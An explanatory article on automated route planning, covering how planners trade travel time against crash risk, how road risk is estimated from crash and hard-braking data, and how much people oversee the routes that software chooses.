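# Safety, speed and human oversight in automated route planning

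## What a route planner does and where people come in

Automated route planning uses software, called a *route planner*, to choose a path from a starting point to a destination. Drivers know it from phone and dashboard navigation, and robotaxis, aircraft, military convoys and planetary rovers also rely on versions of it. The planner scores each available path on travel time, fuel, danger or a mixture of these, and picks the one with the lowest total. The quickest path is not always the safest, so someone has to decide how many extra minutes a given reduction in danger is worth. Designers can decide this long before a trip begins, in which case the traveler can at most accept or refuse the chosen route.

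### Roads as a network

Planners represent a map as a *network*, a set of points joined by *links*. On roads, the points are junctions and the links are the stretches of road between them. The computer-science paper *Efficient Fastest-Path Computations in Road Maps* (2018) assigns each link a travel time equal to its length divided by the highest speed possible there. Travel time can also depend on direction, and it is infinite for going the wrong way down a one-way street. A route is a chain of links, and its travel time is the sum of the links' travel times.

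A link can have a second number for its danger. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the simplest way to handle severity is to fix it, for instance by counting only serious crashes. Suppose a stretch of ring road takes 12 minutes and has 3 serious crashes per million trips, and the city street after it takes 6 minutes and has 1. Together they take 18 minutes, with a risk of 4 per million. Adding the probabilities is an approximation, because it double-counts any trip that would crash on both links, but here the error is about three trips in a trillion.

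Finding the chain of links with the lowest total weight is an old problem with very good solutions. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) surveys them, starting with the standard one, Dijkstra's algorithm. The algorithm gives the starting point a total of zero and every other junction a provisional total of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the junction with the lowest total among those not yet taken, follows each link out of it, and lowers the total of the junction at the far end if the new path gives a lower one. A junction's total is final once the algorithm has taken it, because no link has a negative weight and every unexplored path already has a total at least as high. The search stops when the algorithm takes the destination.

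Newer methods do part of this work in advance. They find driving directions across a continent in milliseconds or less, and some can take in current traffic in under a second on an ordinary server. Bast and colleagues add that all the leading methods are provably exact. So when a modern planner sends a car down a bad road, it has probably found the path with the lowest total weight, and the problem probably lies in the weights that somebody assigned to the links.

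Dijkstra's algorithm ranks junctions by a single total, so a planner with two objectives has to combine them into one cost. An *objective* is a quantity the planner is meant to keep low, such as minutes or crashes. Combining two of them requires a *weight*, which here is the amount of extra time the planner accepts to avoid one unit of risk. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes an indoor robot that has to reach its goal quickly without bumping into obstacles or intruding on private areas. The robot's planner multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. In one example, the robot rejects a path that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If the two paths are otherwise equal, the robot's weight must be at least 12.5 minutes per collision (5 divided by 0.4), even if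 the designer never thought of it in those terms.

Ordinary navigation apps contain weights too. Google Maps has a setting called "Prefer fuel-efficient routes", and Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* explains how to turn it off. The article warns that such a route might add 10 or 15 minutes, but this is an illustration, not a measurement. Its headline is also overstated, since a route that saves fuel need not be the slowest. But a driver who has never opened that menu is using the balance between fuel and time that Google chose.

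### Choosing the route and driving it

Choosing a route is separate from controlling the vehicle, which involves steering, braking and changing lanes to follow that route. Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, part of the Model 3 owner's manual, describes a navigation system that picks the route and an optional feature, Navigate on Autosteer, that changes lanes and steers along it. Drivers can use the navigation system without Navigate on Autosteer. The feature can still affect which route a driver chooses, because it works only on controlled-access roads such as highways, and a driver who wants to use it has a reason to prefer those roads.

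On Mars the two jobs are harder to separate. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover for NASA, normally plan a drive as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles. AutoNav has only the rover's own view of the ground and cannot plan far ahead, as Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains. But it compares several possible paths as it drives, so the rover makes small route choices within the larger route chosen on Earth.

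### The person's part in the choice

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles. A ten-level scale named after them runs from full human control to full computer autonomy. Five arrangements along that scale appear in route planning.

Some route planners let the driver choose from a list of routes. After a Tesla driver enters a destination, the map can display up to three routes with the travel time and traffic on each. If the driver does not pick one within the timeout period, the car takes the fastest. In *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Daniel (2026) announced that Google Maps would tell drivers about the trade-offs between alternatives, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. Neither Tesla's comparison nor Daniel's examples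 include safety, so they give little help to a driver looking for the less dangerous road.

In a narrower arrangement, the planner suggests one route and a person, the *reviewer*, can accept, change or reject it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with this arrangement for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent, RoboLeader, proposed detours for them to accept or reject. In one experiment they had information about the current route only, and in the other they also had information about the proposed detour. The difference matters because a reviewer who knows nothing about the detour can judge only whether the current route looks bad.

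JPL used the same arrangement on Mars for two drives by the Perseverance rover, of 210 and 246 metres, on 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, set the waypoints from orbital images and data on the slope of the terrain. Such drives are risky. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again. Before the Perseverance drives, engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA describes the route as the work of AI "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft, but Anthropic says the JPL engineers who reviewed the plan made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not had, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the rover drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely. Anthropic has an interest in calling the changes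 minor. Even so, this is a good example of useful review, because the reviewers had evidence that the planner lacked.

*Replanning* means computing the route again after the map, traffic, hazards or settings have changed. When the driver has a veto, the new route takes effect unless the driver rejects it. A Tesla can reroute when traffic threatens a delay, and a driver who objects has to tap the notification to decline. Android Central's opinion piece *Is anyone else sick of this unreliable Google Maps tool?* describes much the same process in Google Maps, and criticizes the app for moving drivers off a route they chose with care unless they cancel quickly enough. Its evidence is one bad afternoon near San Jose and stories from friends, which is too little to judge how often the new route is worse, though the mechanism itself is easier to confirm. A reader's comment below the article points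 out that a motorcyclist with both hands on the handlebar and the phone in a pocket cannot decline the new route.

Sometimes people learn of the choice only after the software has made it. Radio signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can approve AutoNav's decisions as they happen. Rover planners study them later with a visualization tool called Caspian, which helps them see why the rover took one path over the others, as NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains. In aviation, Garmin's Autoland system, described in heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, can take over an aircraft when it detects that the pilot can no longer act. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel, runway length and terrain, and informs air traffic control and nearby pilots. It doesn't wait for approval from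 them or from anyone aboard, because it is meant for emergencies in which the pilot can't respond.

Finally, the planner may not tell the person about the choice at all. Roy Williams (2011) announced on Google's Maps blog that the company's phone navigation would use current and historical traffic to select the fastest of several alternatives and guide the driver along it automatically. The driver sees the selected route, but not necessarily that there were alternatives or why it was selected. Fifteen years later, Daniel described Google's search for the best route as work that goes on "behind the scenes".

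Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Sheridan and Verplank's single scale from human to computer implies that every increase in automation reduces human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so a design can score high on both, and reports that Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the levels. One of Tesla's settings supports his case. Drivers can specify the minimum number of minutes a new route must save before the car reroutes them. A driver who enters 10 sets a condition for every detour without approving each one, which arguably has more effect than tapping a notification in heavy traffic. But the setting covers only time, so it would allow a detour that saves 11 minutes on a much more dangerous road.

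Shneiderman also traces the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels, the usual scale for self-driving cars, to the same one-dimensional thinking. The levels describe who controls the vehicle, not who chose the route. A driver at level 0, who does all the steering and braking, may be following a route that software chose alone.

### Three routes to one destination

Take an invented case in which a planner has found three ways to make the same trip.

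| Route | Travel time | Serious crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 8 |
| B | 36 minutes | 5.5 |
| C | 40 minutes | 2 |

Each of these routes is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other route beats it on one objective without being worse on another. A is the fastest and C has the fewest crashes. B is safer than A but 6 minutes slower, and 4 minutes faster than C but more dangerous, so neither is better than B on both objectives. If the planner had also found a 38-minute route with 6 crashes per million trips, it could have discarded it without consulting anyone, because B is both faster and safer.

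The choice between routes A and C feels different when the same figures are given in other units. On a single trip, the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 125,000 by route A and 1 in 500,000 by route C, and most people would find it hard to care about either. A commuter who makes the trip 500 times a year saves about 83 hours by taking A instead of C, but raises the expected number of serious crashes from 0.001 to 0.004 a year. A fleet that makes a million trips by A instead of C saves about 19 years of travel time and has six more serious crashes. These descriptions are all correct, but none settles whether the time saved is worth the added danger. An ambulance crew with a patient on board and a school bus operator could both be right to choose different routes from the same table.

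The table also doesn't show where the risk figures in its last column come from. Anyone can check the travel times with a clock, but risk is harder to check. If 1,000 vehicles a day took each route for this trip, we would expect about two serious crashes a year on route B and about three on route A, and chance could easily reverse that order in any given year. The risk figures therefore have to come from better evidence than a short count of crashes on one road, and a reviewer needs to know what that evidence is.

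Someone also has to set the weight, perhaps the software company, the fleet owner, a regulator or the driver. The method for applying it also matters because two reasonable methods can pick different routes from these same three rows. If somebody lowers the weight on crashes, the planner can switch from C to A even though no road has changed. A reviewer may then see only a new line on the map and an earlier arrival time. The same line would appear if a flood had closed routes B and C, and it is far from obvious that people can tell that justified switch from one caused by a lower weight on crashes.

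## Estimating the danger of a route and the time it takes to avoid it

Estimates of road danger usually start from police crash reports and traffic counts. A route planner needs the chance of harm to one vehicle making one trip along one link. Each step in deriving that figure from the records involves assumptions, and some of them can change which route looks safest.

### From crash reports to the risk of one trip

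The first step is to match each crash to a link. Skaug and Nojoumian (2026) did this for Ohio in *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, using 3.3 million crashes from January 2013 to February 2025. Errors enter at this step, and they cite a review in which almost 27% of police crash reports gave the wrong location. Some of those errors moved a crash to a neighboring or parallel road.

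To account for traffic volume, the number of crashes on a link is divided by the *vehicle-miles* driven on it, which gives a crash rate. Vehicle-miles are the link's length multiplied by its daily traffic and the number of days.

| | Motorway link | City street |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 miles | 2 miles |
| Vehicles per day | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes in 5 years | 180 | 40 |
| Vehicle-miles in 5 years | 182.5 million | 14.6 million |
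| Crashes per million vehicle-miles | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The motorway has four and a half times as many crashes, but a driver is almost three times as likely to crash on the street. A planner that used the raw counts would send cars down the street. The same reversal occurs on real roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) covers ten years of crashes in California and Virginia. California's controlled-access highways had 945,967 crashes and its local roads had 201,656, but the local roads had the higher average rate, at 7.54 crashes per million vehicle-miles compared with 5.07 on the highways.

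Traffic counts are scarce, though. Ohio's road inventory has counts for only 30% of its 418,329 segments, so Skaug and Nojoumian trained a machine-learning model to estimate the rest. It explained 92% of the variation in the counts held back for testing, but much of that was the difference between busy and quiet types of road. Among ramps alone, it explained 25%. On township roads, its average error was 555 vehicles a day, which is a lot for a minor road. If 500 vehicles a day use a road and the model estimates 1,055, the road's crash rate will look less than half as high as it is.

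Even with perfect counts, chance has a large effect on a short record, and a statistical model helps by pooling similar links. Li and colleagues use negative binomial regression, a standard method for crash counts that vary more than a constant rate would produce. In simplified form, their model is:

expected crashes = vehicle-miles × exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Each X is a feature of the link, such as its number of lanes, and each β measures how strongly crashes rise or fall with that feature. The coefficient for having a ramp was 1.24 in California, so a link with a ramp had about 3.5 times (e^1.24) the crash rate of an otherwise similar link. In Virginia the coefficient was 0.52, which gives a factor of 1.7. Using a model fitted in one state to predict crashes in the other would therefore misestimate the effect of ramps by a factor of about two.

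Engineers can also use the empirical Bayes method, which takes a weighted average of the model's estimate and the link's own crash record, giving the record more weight when it contains more data. Suppose a quiet link has had no crashes, while similar links average 2 crashes per million vehicle-miles. If the method gives the average for similar links a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 1.6 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0), which is much more believable than zero. Skaug and Nojoumian recommend this method for links with little data, but their planner doesn't use it.

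The last step is to multiply the rate by the length of the link, which gives about 5.5 crashes per million trips for the 2-mile city street in the table. The chance that a given car is in a crash is higher than this, because a collision between two cars counts as one crash but involves both of them.

A planner can then add up the risks of the links. *SafeRNet* (2018) gives a slightly more exact version, in which the probability of completing a route safely is the product of the probabilities for each link. Route-finding algorithms need sums, so the planner gives each link a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its safe probability. The route with the lowest total weight is then the one with the highest product. Both versions treat links as independent, but they often aren't. Skaug and Nojoumian point out that one bad interchange can affect the risk on several links that meet there.

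### Near-crashes and hard braking

On many local roads, it takes years to record enough crashes for a useful estimate. Researchers therefore look for a *surrogate measure*, something that happens more often than crashes and rises and falls with them. Hard braking is popular because cars and phones can detect it. Arora and Li (2026) define it as slowing by more than 3 metres per second every second in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*. In the Google data from California and Virginia, 18 times as many road segments had a hard-braking event as had a reported crash.

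Li and colleagues' best example is a freeway merge near San Francisco, where traffic from Highway 880 joins Highway 101 just before other drivers leave it. The merge had about 70 times the average hard-braking rate for Californian freeways, and for ten years it had a crash roughly every six weeks. Braking data would have revealed the danger without a decade of crash reports. But they present the merge as the Californian freeway segment with the highest crash rate, so it can't show how well hard braking indicates crash risk on ordinary roads.

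The regression is a better test, and its results are mixed. After accounting for road type, ramps, lanes and curves, the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a road with twice the hard-braking rate has a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only about 1.4% higher in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a small effect easily can be. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk. That seems too strong for California, where the difference would rarely be large enough to help choose between two similar roads. Google also plans to offer the data to transport agencies, so it has an interest in hard braking being seen as reliable.

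Counts of surrogate events, such as harsh braking, need to be adjusted for traffic volume just as crash counts do. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) covers 3.4 million harsh driving events on 24,673 road segments in Milan. It describes a regression in which segment length and the number of passing vehicles were the strongest positive predictors of harsh braking. A map of raw braking counts therefore largely shows which segments are long and busy.

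Where drivers brake on a link also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a comparison of braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. The crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line. Eight intersections is a small sample, and hard braking should predict rear-end crashes better than other kinds, since a driver who falls asleep and leaves a rural road, for example, may not brake at all.

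Hard-braking data from phones is also an estimate. *Smartphone-based Hard Braking Events Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* uses a machine-learning model to infer hard braking from a phone's sensors. The model scores 0.83 on a scale where a perfect detector would score 1, far better than the simpler methods tested against it. An event in the data may still be a false alarm, and some real events are missing.

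A planner may find that the surrogate and the crash record disagree. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Telematics Traffic Records Roadmap* (2026) describes a pilot in which traffic-safety staff found places with risky driving that did not yet stand out in the crash data. The word "yet" implies that crashes will follow, but these places could be early warnings or false alarms, and only later crash records can show which.

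### Adding the consequences

A crash can mean a scratched bumper or several deaths, so many planners estimate *expected harm*, the probability of each event multiplied by its consequence. For trucks that carry hazardous cargo, the traditional measure adds this product over all the links of a route:

risk of route = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

Here p is the probability of an accident that releases the cargo on a link, and C is the consequence, often the number of people living close enough to be harmed. A city link with a release probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 people nearby has an expected harm of 0.01 people per trip. A country link with four times the release probability but 500 people nearby has an expected harm of 0.002. The truck should take the country road, even though an accident that releases the cargo is more likely there. The sum gives no extra weight to catastrophes, which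 is one reason some planners treat rare, severe outcomes separately.

For ordinary cars, the consequence of a crash is usually measured in money. Skaug and Nojoumian use US Federal Highway Administration estimates of $11,295,400 for a fatal crash and $11,900 for a crash without injuries, in 2016 dollars. One fatal crash counts as much as 949 crashes without injuries, so a single death can dominate the figure for a quiet road for years. The severity codes are also unreliable because they depend on a police officer's judgment at the scene. In a study of Wisconsin records that Skaug and Nojoumian cite, about 65% of the injuries that officers coded as serious were actually less severe. Recoding a crash one level down, from serious to minor injury, cuts its estimated cost from $655,000 to $198,500.

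Aircraft and rover planners can't look up past crashes for each stretch of sky or Martian ground, so they rely mostly on physical conditions. For a crewed aircraft, Autoland weighs factors such as weather and terrain when it selects an airport. For a drone flying over a town, designers can estimate expected casualties on the ground by multiplying the chance of failure by the number of people in the area where the drone would fall and the chance that a hit would be fatal. Rover planners consider slopes, rocks too tall to drive over and loose sand of the kind that trapped Spirit. Somebody has to decide how dangerous a 20-degree slope is before a planner can trade that danger against time, because the angle alone doesn't give a probability of harm.

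### Comparing the safest route with the fastest

Four research groups have measured how far the safest route differs from the fastest. *Real-time safest route identification* (Ghoul, Sayed and Fu, 2023) used drone recordings of traffic on a grid of 102 intersections in Athens to identify near-crashes, known as traffic conflicts. It then estimated how often a near-crash would have been a crash, using extreme value theory, a way to estimate the chance of an event too rare to observe from the pattern of less extreme ones. Lord and Sohrabi, whose work appears in Texas A&M Engineering's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022), modeled crash risk on more than 29,000 road segments between five metropolitan areas, using road design, traffic, weather and past crashes.

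The other two studies used simpler measures. In *Towards drivers' safety with multi-criteria car navigation systems*, Solé, Sammarco and colleagues (2022) collected 3,170 paths for 600 trips in London. They gave each path an accident score by adding up the severity ratings and casualties of the accidents along it in 2018. Skaug and Nojoumian tested 56 commuter trips in Ohio. They ranked links by crash rate on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored each route by the average rank of its links, weighted by length.

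The published percentages have different baselines, so the table converts them to compare the safer route with the fastest or default one.

| Study | Place | Risk on the safer route | Extra travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoul and colleagues | Athens | 22% lower on average | 11% on average |
| Texas A&M Engineering | Texas | about 19% lower | about 9% |
| Solé and colleagues | London | accident score about 32% lower | not stated for this route |
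| Skaug and Nojoumian | Ohio | risk score 10.8% lower (median), 22.5% (mean) | 21 seconds (median), 142 seconds (mean) |

In Athens the safest route was also the fastest for 23% of the trips, and on average the two routes shared 54% of their links. If the averages for risk and time include these trips, drivers whose two routes differed could cut their risk by about 29% with about 14% more travel time.

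The Texas averages don't show how much the trade-off between time and safety varies by route. Between Austin and Houston, the safer route would take 11% longer and reduce the daily probability of a crash by only 1%. The university's summary also reports its main result imprecisely, giving the extra risk of the quicker route as 23% in one place and 20% for a particular pair of cities. Lord and Sohrabi's model didn't account for crash severity or the specific risks of intersections.

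In London, the fastest route had an accident score 47% higher than the route with the fewest accidents. A third route, which balanced seven criteria, took only 3% longer than the fastest. Because the 3% doesn't apply to the route with the fewest accidents, these figures don't show that Londoners can get rid of the whole 47% for 3% more time. The accident score also doesn't account for traffic volume, so a busy street scores badly even if each driver on it is fairly safe. Avoiding accidents doesn't necessarily mean avoiding other dangers, since the routes with the least crime had about 60% more accident casualties than the routes with the fewest accidents.

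In Ohio the typical gain was small, and at least a quarter of the trips had no reduction in the risk score. In one example, the safer route reduced the score from 0.433 to 0.281 and added 1.3 km and 89 seconds of driving. The score fell by 35%, but the chance of a crash may have fallen by much more or much less, because the score is based on ranks, which don't show how far apart two crash rates are. The score is also an average along the route, so a long detour can lower it while increasing the total risk of the trip. Skaug and Nojoumian also report that 19 of the 56 safer routes were shorter, which conflicts with their table, where the 25th percentile of the change in distance is zero.

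The ranking is described as comparing each link only with others of its type, so an average motorway and an average back road would both score 0.5. A National Academies review of truck safety put the risk on undivided roads at two to five times the risk on divided ones, so a planner using this ranking would miss one of the largest differences in road safety. But the published medians are 0.81 for unclassified roads and 0.33 for service roads, which suggests that the software may have ranked all types together.

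All four groups judged the safer routes with the same risk estimates used to find them, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Suppose three routes each have a true risk of 5 crashes per million trips, but errors make the estimates 4, 5 and 6. A planner will pick the first route, and its estimated risk will be 20% lower than the second's, although the driver is no safer. It is hard to know how much of the 22% in Athens comes from this effect. The model there shares information between links, which should reduce the exaggeration.

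### Evidence from drivers on the road

None of the four studies tested safer routes directly by sending some drivers along them and counting their crashes. The existing field evidence is indirect.

Telematics Wire's *TNEDICCA and Geotab collaborate to help reduce traffic crash risk* reports a company analysis of more than 600 million trips by over 800,000 vehicles. Crash risk varied by a factor of three and a half depending on the routes vehicles took, even after adjusting for miles driven. The source is a press release from companies with a product to sell. The analysis also compares different vehicles, which can differ in more than their routes, as a delivery van in a city center and a family car in the suburbs do.

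A small field trial with older drivers came closer. Researchers put recording devices in the cars of 33 people aged 65 or over and, after a month of ordinary driving, gave them online diaries with feedback on their trips and lower-risk alternatives. Over the four months, the expected crash rate fell by about 14%, from 1 in 6,172 trips to 1 in 7,173. The drivers did change how and where they drove, but the crash rate was still an estimate. At four trips a day each, they would have had about two crashes in the three months with feedback, far too few to check the estimate.

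*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a much larger rerouting experiment, which aimed to reduce congestion rather than improve safety. Google Maps guided drivers in ten US cities away from about 100 congested road segments per city, alternating daily between the altered and the normal routing for six months. The change affected under 2% of observed trips and raised speeds on the targeted segments by around 2%. The paper reports speeds and fuel use but not crashes.

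A similar trial could test safer routes, but it would have to be large. At a rate of 1 crash in 6,172 trips, researchers would need around nine million trips, half of them on the safer routes, for an 80% chance of detecting a 14% reduction. Copying the congestion experiment exactly wouldn't be enough. If only 2% of trips change and each becomes 20% safer, crashes across the city fall by 0.4% at most, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

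PhoneArena's *New Google Maps feature directs drivers away from accident-prone routes* reports that Google Maps would steer drivers away from roads where hard braking is common, and that this could eliminate over 100 million hard-braking events a year. That figure is a forecast of hard braking, not crashes. If crashes fall as little with braking as the Californian regression suggests, even a large drop in hard braking could prevent few crashes.

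### Old records and empty roads

A long crash record reduces the effect of chance but includes conditions that no longer exist. If a city rebuilt a dangerous junction two years ago, a ten-year average still includes eight years of crashes at the old one. Skaug and Nojoumian suggest giving recent years more weight, which helps with the junction but leaves less data for every other link. An average of past years also can't show a hazard that appeared this morning. The National Academies review describes highway work zones as very high-risk areas for all vehicles, especially large trucks, and many last only a few weeks.

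Risk also changes during the day, but the Ohio planner uses a single figure for all hours. In *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem* (2017), one route appeared safest in both rush hours, but the safest choice changed erratically at night. Adjusting for congestion isn't simple either. *Understanding the Effect of Traffic Congestion on Accidents Using Big Data* (Sánchez González, Bedoya-Maya and Calatayud, 2021) cites a review of more than 70 studies that suggests four different relationships between congestion and accidents.

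A road's crash rate is also an average over the people who drove it, and they may know the road better than a driver the planner sends there. The National Academies review recommends giving truck drivers familiar routes where possible, partly for safety. Payyanadan (2018) found that older drivers preferred familiar routes because they seemed shorter and more direct, with little traffic. An unfamiliar detour may therefore be less safe for them than its crash rate suggests, and none of the four comparisons accounts for this.

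The simplest error, treating every link with no recorded crashes as safe, may also be the most dangerous. A link can have no recorded crashes because it is safe, because hardly anyone uses it, or because nobody collected the reports. If the software stores all three cases as zero, it will rate an unknown road as the safest on the map, and the planner will favor it. The Google data contain a mild version of this problem. Segments with no recorded hard braking had a slightly higher crash rate than those with the lowest measured braking rates, because many of them had too little traffic to record any.

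Missing data are common, too. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) describes reliable road-safety information as extremely scarce, and Skaug and Nojoumian had no measured risk for about 95% of their network. They gave each unmeasured link the median risk for its type of road. This is much better than assuming zero risk, but two unmeasured residential streets get the same score even if one has a blind bend.

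Photographs could help tell such streets apart. *FARSA* (2019) trained a neural network to rate road safety from street-level images and used the ratings to adjust link costs in a route planner. In its example from a large US city, the planner replaced a road rated 1 or 2 with a longer route on a road rated 4 or 5, which had wider lanes, better pavement and a physical median. A blind bend would probably show up in such photographs, but someone would still have to work out how much crash rates differ between roads rated 2 and 4.

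## Methods for choosing between a faster route and a safer one

Once every link has a travel time and a risk estimate, the planner needs a rule for choosing between routes. The three invented routes from earlier make the rules easy to compare. Route A takes 30 minutes and has 8 serious crashes per million trips, B takes 36 minutes and has 5.5, and C takes 40 minutes and has 2.

### Weighted sums

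The most common method is the *weighted sum*, which the indoor robot described earlier also used. With time and risk, the formula is:

score = time + w × risk

Here w is the weight on risk, in minutes per serious crash per million trips. A route's score is the sum of its links' scores, so the planner can run Dijkstra's algorithm on the link scores and finish about as quickly as if it were looking for the fastest route.

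| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 41.5 | 42 | A |
| 1.67 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 43.3 | A or C |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 44 | C |
| 3 | 54 | 52.5 | 46 | C |

A and C tie when w is about 1.67 (10 divided by 6), because C takes 10 minutes longer and has 6 fewer crashes per million trips. B never has the lowest score, because w would have to be above 2.4 for B to beat A and below 1.14 for B to beat C. These limits follow from B being 6 minutes slower than A with 2.5 fewer crashes, and 4 minutes faster than C with 3.5 more crashes.

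A graph shows why the planner never chooses B, whatever the value of w. With risk on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, each route is a point, and better routes lie toward the bottom left. For a given w, all points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and a larger w makes the line steeper. Finding the lowest score is like sliding a ruler up from the bottom left, without changing its tilt, until it touches a route. The straight line from A to C passes through 34.2 minutes at a risk of 5.5. B has the same risk but takes 36 minutes, so it lies 1.8 minutes above that line, and the ruler always reaches A or C first. If a new bypass cut B to 34 minutes, B would lie just below the line, and the planner would choose it for any w between 1.6 and 1.71.

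In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues tested how many routes a weighted sum misses. They simulated a robot in a cluttered building, with path length and closeness to obstacles as the objectives, and tried 2,000 random sets of weights. The weighted sum found 15 different Pareto-optimal paths, while a method that can reach every Pareto-optimal path found 69. The missed paths included some that went between the obstacles and balanced the two objectives. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) explains that a weighted sum misses paths when there is more than one way around an obstacle.

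The count overstates the loss, since many of the missed paths were close to ones the weighted sum found. Kalavadia and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of possible combinations of the objectives that at least one of the discovered paths could match or beat. Coverage was 0.68 for the weighted sum and 0.77 for the other method. When they added risk zones as a third objective, the figures were 0.77 and 0.79.

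The other method, the *weighted maximum*, scores a route by its worse objective instead of the total:

score = the larger of time and k × risk

With k at 5, A scores 40 (5 × 8), B scores 36 and C scores 40, so B wins, as it does for any k between 4.5 and about 7.3. But at k = 5, B's risk has no effect on its score, so a safer 36-minute route with a risk of 3 would only tie with it. Kalavadia and colleagues describe a small extra term that breaks such ties. The method is also slow because a route's maximum can't be found by adding up a score for each link. On a map of about 1,500 points with three objectives, an exact solver took 84.5 seconds on average. Kalavadia and colleagues' approximate solver took 6.9 seconds, with scores 2.7% worse on average, but a city's road network can have hundreds of thousands of junctions.

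A fleet operator may not need B. If it sends 58% of trips by A and 42% by C, the average risk is 5.5 and the average time is 34.2 minutes, which is faster than sending everyone by B. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect for a rescue robot with three Pareto-optimal routes past a group of fires. The robot can achieve the averages in between only by choosing a route at random. Mixing routes is much less helpful to a passenger, who faces a risk of either 8 or 2 on any one trip. Someone who has 37 minutes and wants a risk below 6 still needs B.

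Planners can also use weighted sums to build a list of routes. The usual procedure finds the fastest and safest routes, calculates the weight at which they tie, and searches again with that weight. If the search finds a new route, the planner repeats the procedure between that route and each of the first two. With A and C, the second search uses a weight of 1.67 and finds A or C again, so the procedure stops without finding B.

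*Modeling the Travel Time—Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (Avci, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this procedure to trade travel time against air pollution in New York City. The procedure found an average of 4.5 routes per trip, compared with 2.4 from a search with 25 evenly spaced weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first search used pollution levels from 9 a.m. and the second used levels from 5 p.m. The published formula also gives a weight exactly 1 lower than the one at which two routes tie. For A and C it would give 0.67, and the search would miss even the improved 34-minute version of B. The error matters less when the tying weight is large.

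### Risk limits

A *risk limit* is a ceiling that a route must not exceed, however fast it is. The planner looks for the fastest route that stays under it:

minimize time, subject to risk ≤ R

A risk ceiling of 6 rules out A, and the planner chooses B because it is faster than C. A ceiling of 5 also rules out B, which leaves C. This method can select any Pareto-optimal route if the ceiling is set to that route's risk. It is also easier to check than a weighted sum, because a reviewer can compare a route's risk with the ceiling without interpreting a weight of 1.67.

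The main drawback of a ceiling is that a route either passes or fails. Lowering the ceiling from 5.5 to 5.4 adds 4 minutes to the trip, even though few risk estimates are accurate to within 0.1. If B's true risk is 6.5 but the estimate is 5.5, B will pass a ceiling of 6 that it should fail. The planner also ignores differences in risk below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 8, it would choose A even if a new road offered a 31-minute trip with a risk of 1, which almost anyone would prefer.

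The limit can also apply to time, so the planner looks for the safest route within a given delay. If the trip may take at most 20% longer than the fastest route, the limit is 36 minutes and the planner chooses B. *A Framework for Risk-Aware Routing of Connected Vehicles via Artificial Intelligence* (Cardellini, Dodaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a traffic-control system that avoids routes much longer than the shortest one, because drivers might not follow them. The system also removes paths with narrow streets before the search begins.

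Removing dangerous links is quick, but it doesn't limit a route's total risk. Even if every link passes, a route of 20 links with a risk of 0.5 each has a total risk of 10, which is worse than route A. Cardellini and colleagues tested their system on simulated traffic in Bologna and Milton Keynes. They reported travel times, speeds and delays but no crashes, so the tests don't show whether removing paths made anyone safer.

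#### Why the ceiling makes the search hard

Dijkstra's algorithm needs to store only the best route to each junction. With a risk limit, the fastest route to a junction may use up so much of the permitted risk that the trip cannot be completed within the limit. The planner therefore has to store slower, safer routes as well, and there can be a great many. If a trip passes through 30 towns, each with a fast main street and a safer bypass, there are more than a billion combinations (2³⁰), and each can have a different total time and risk.

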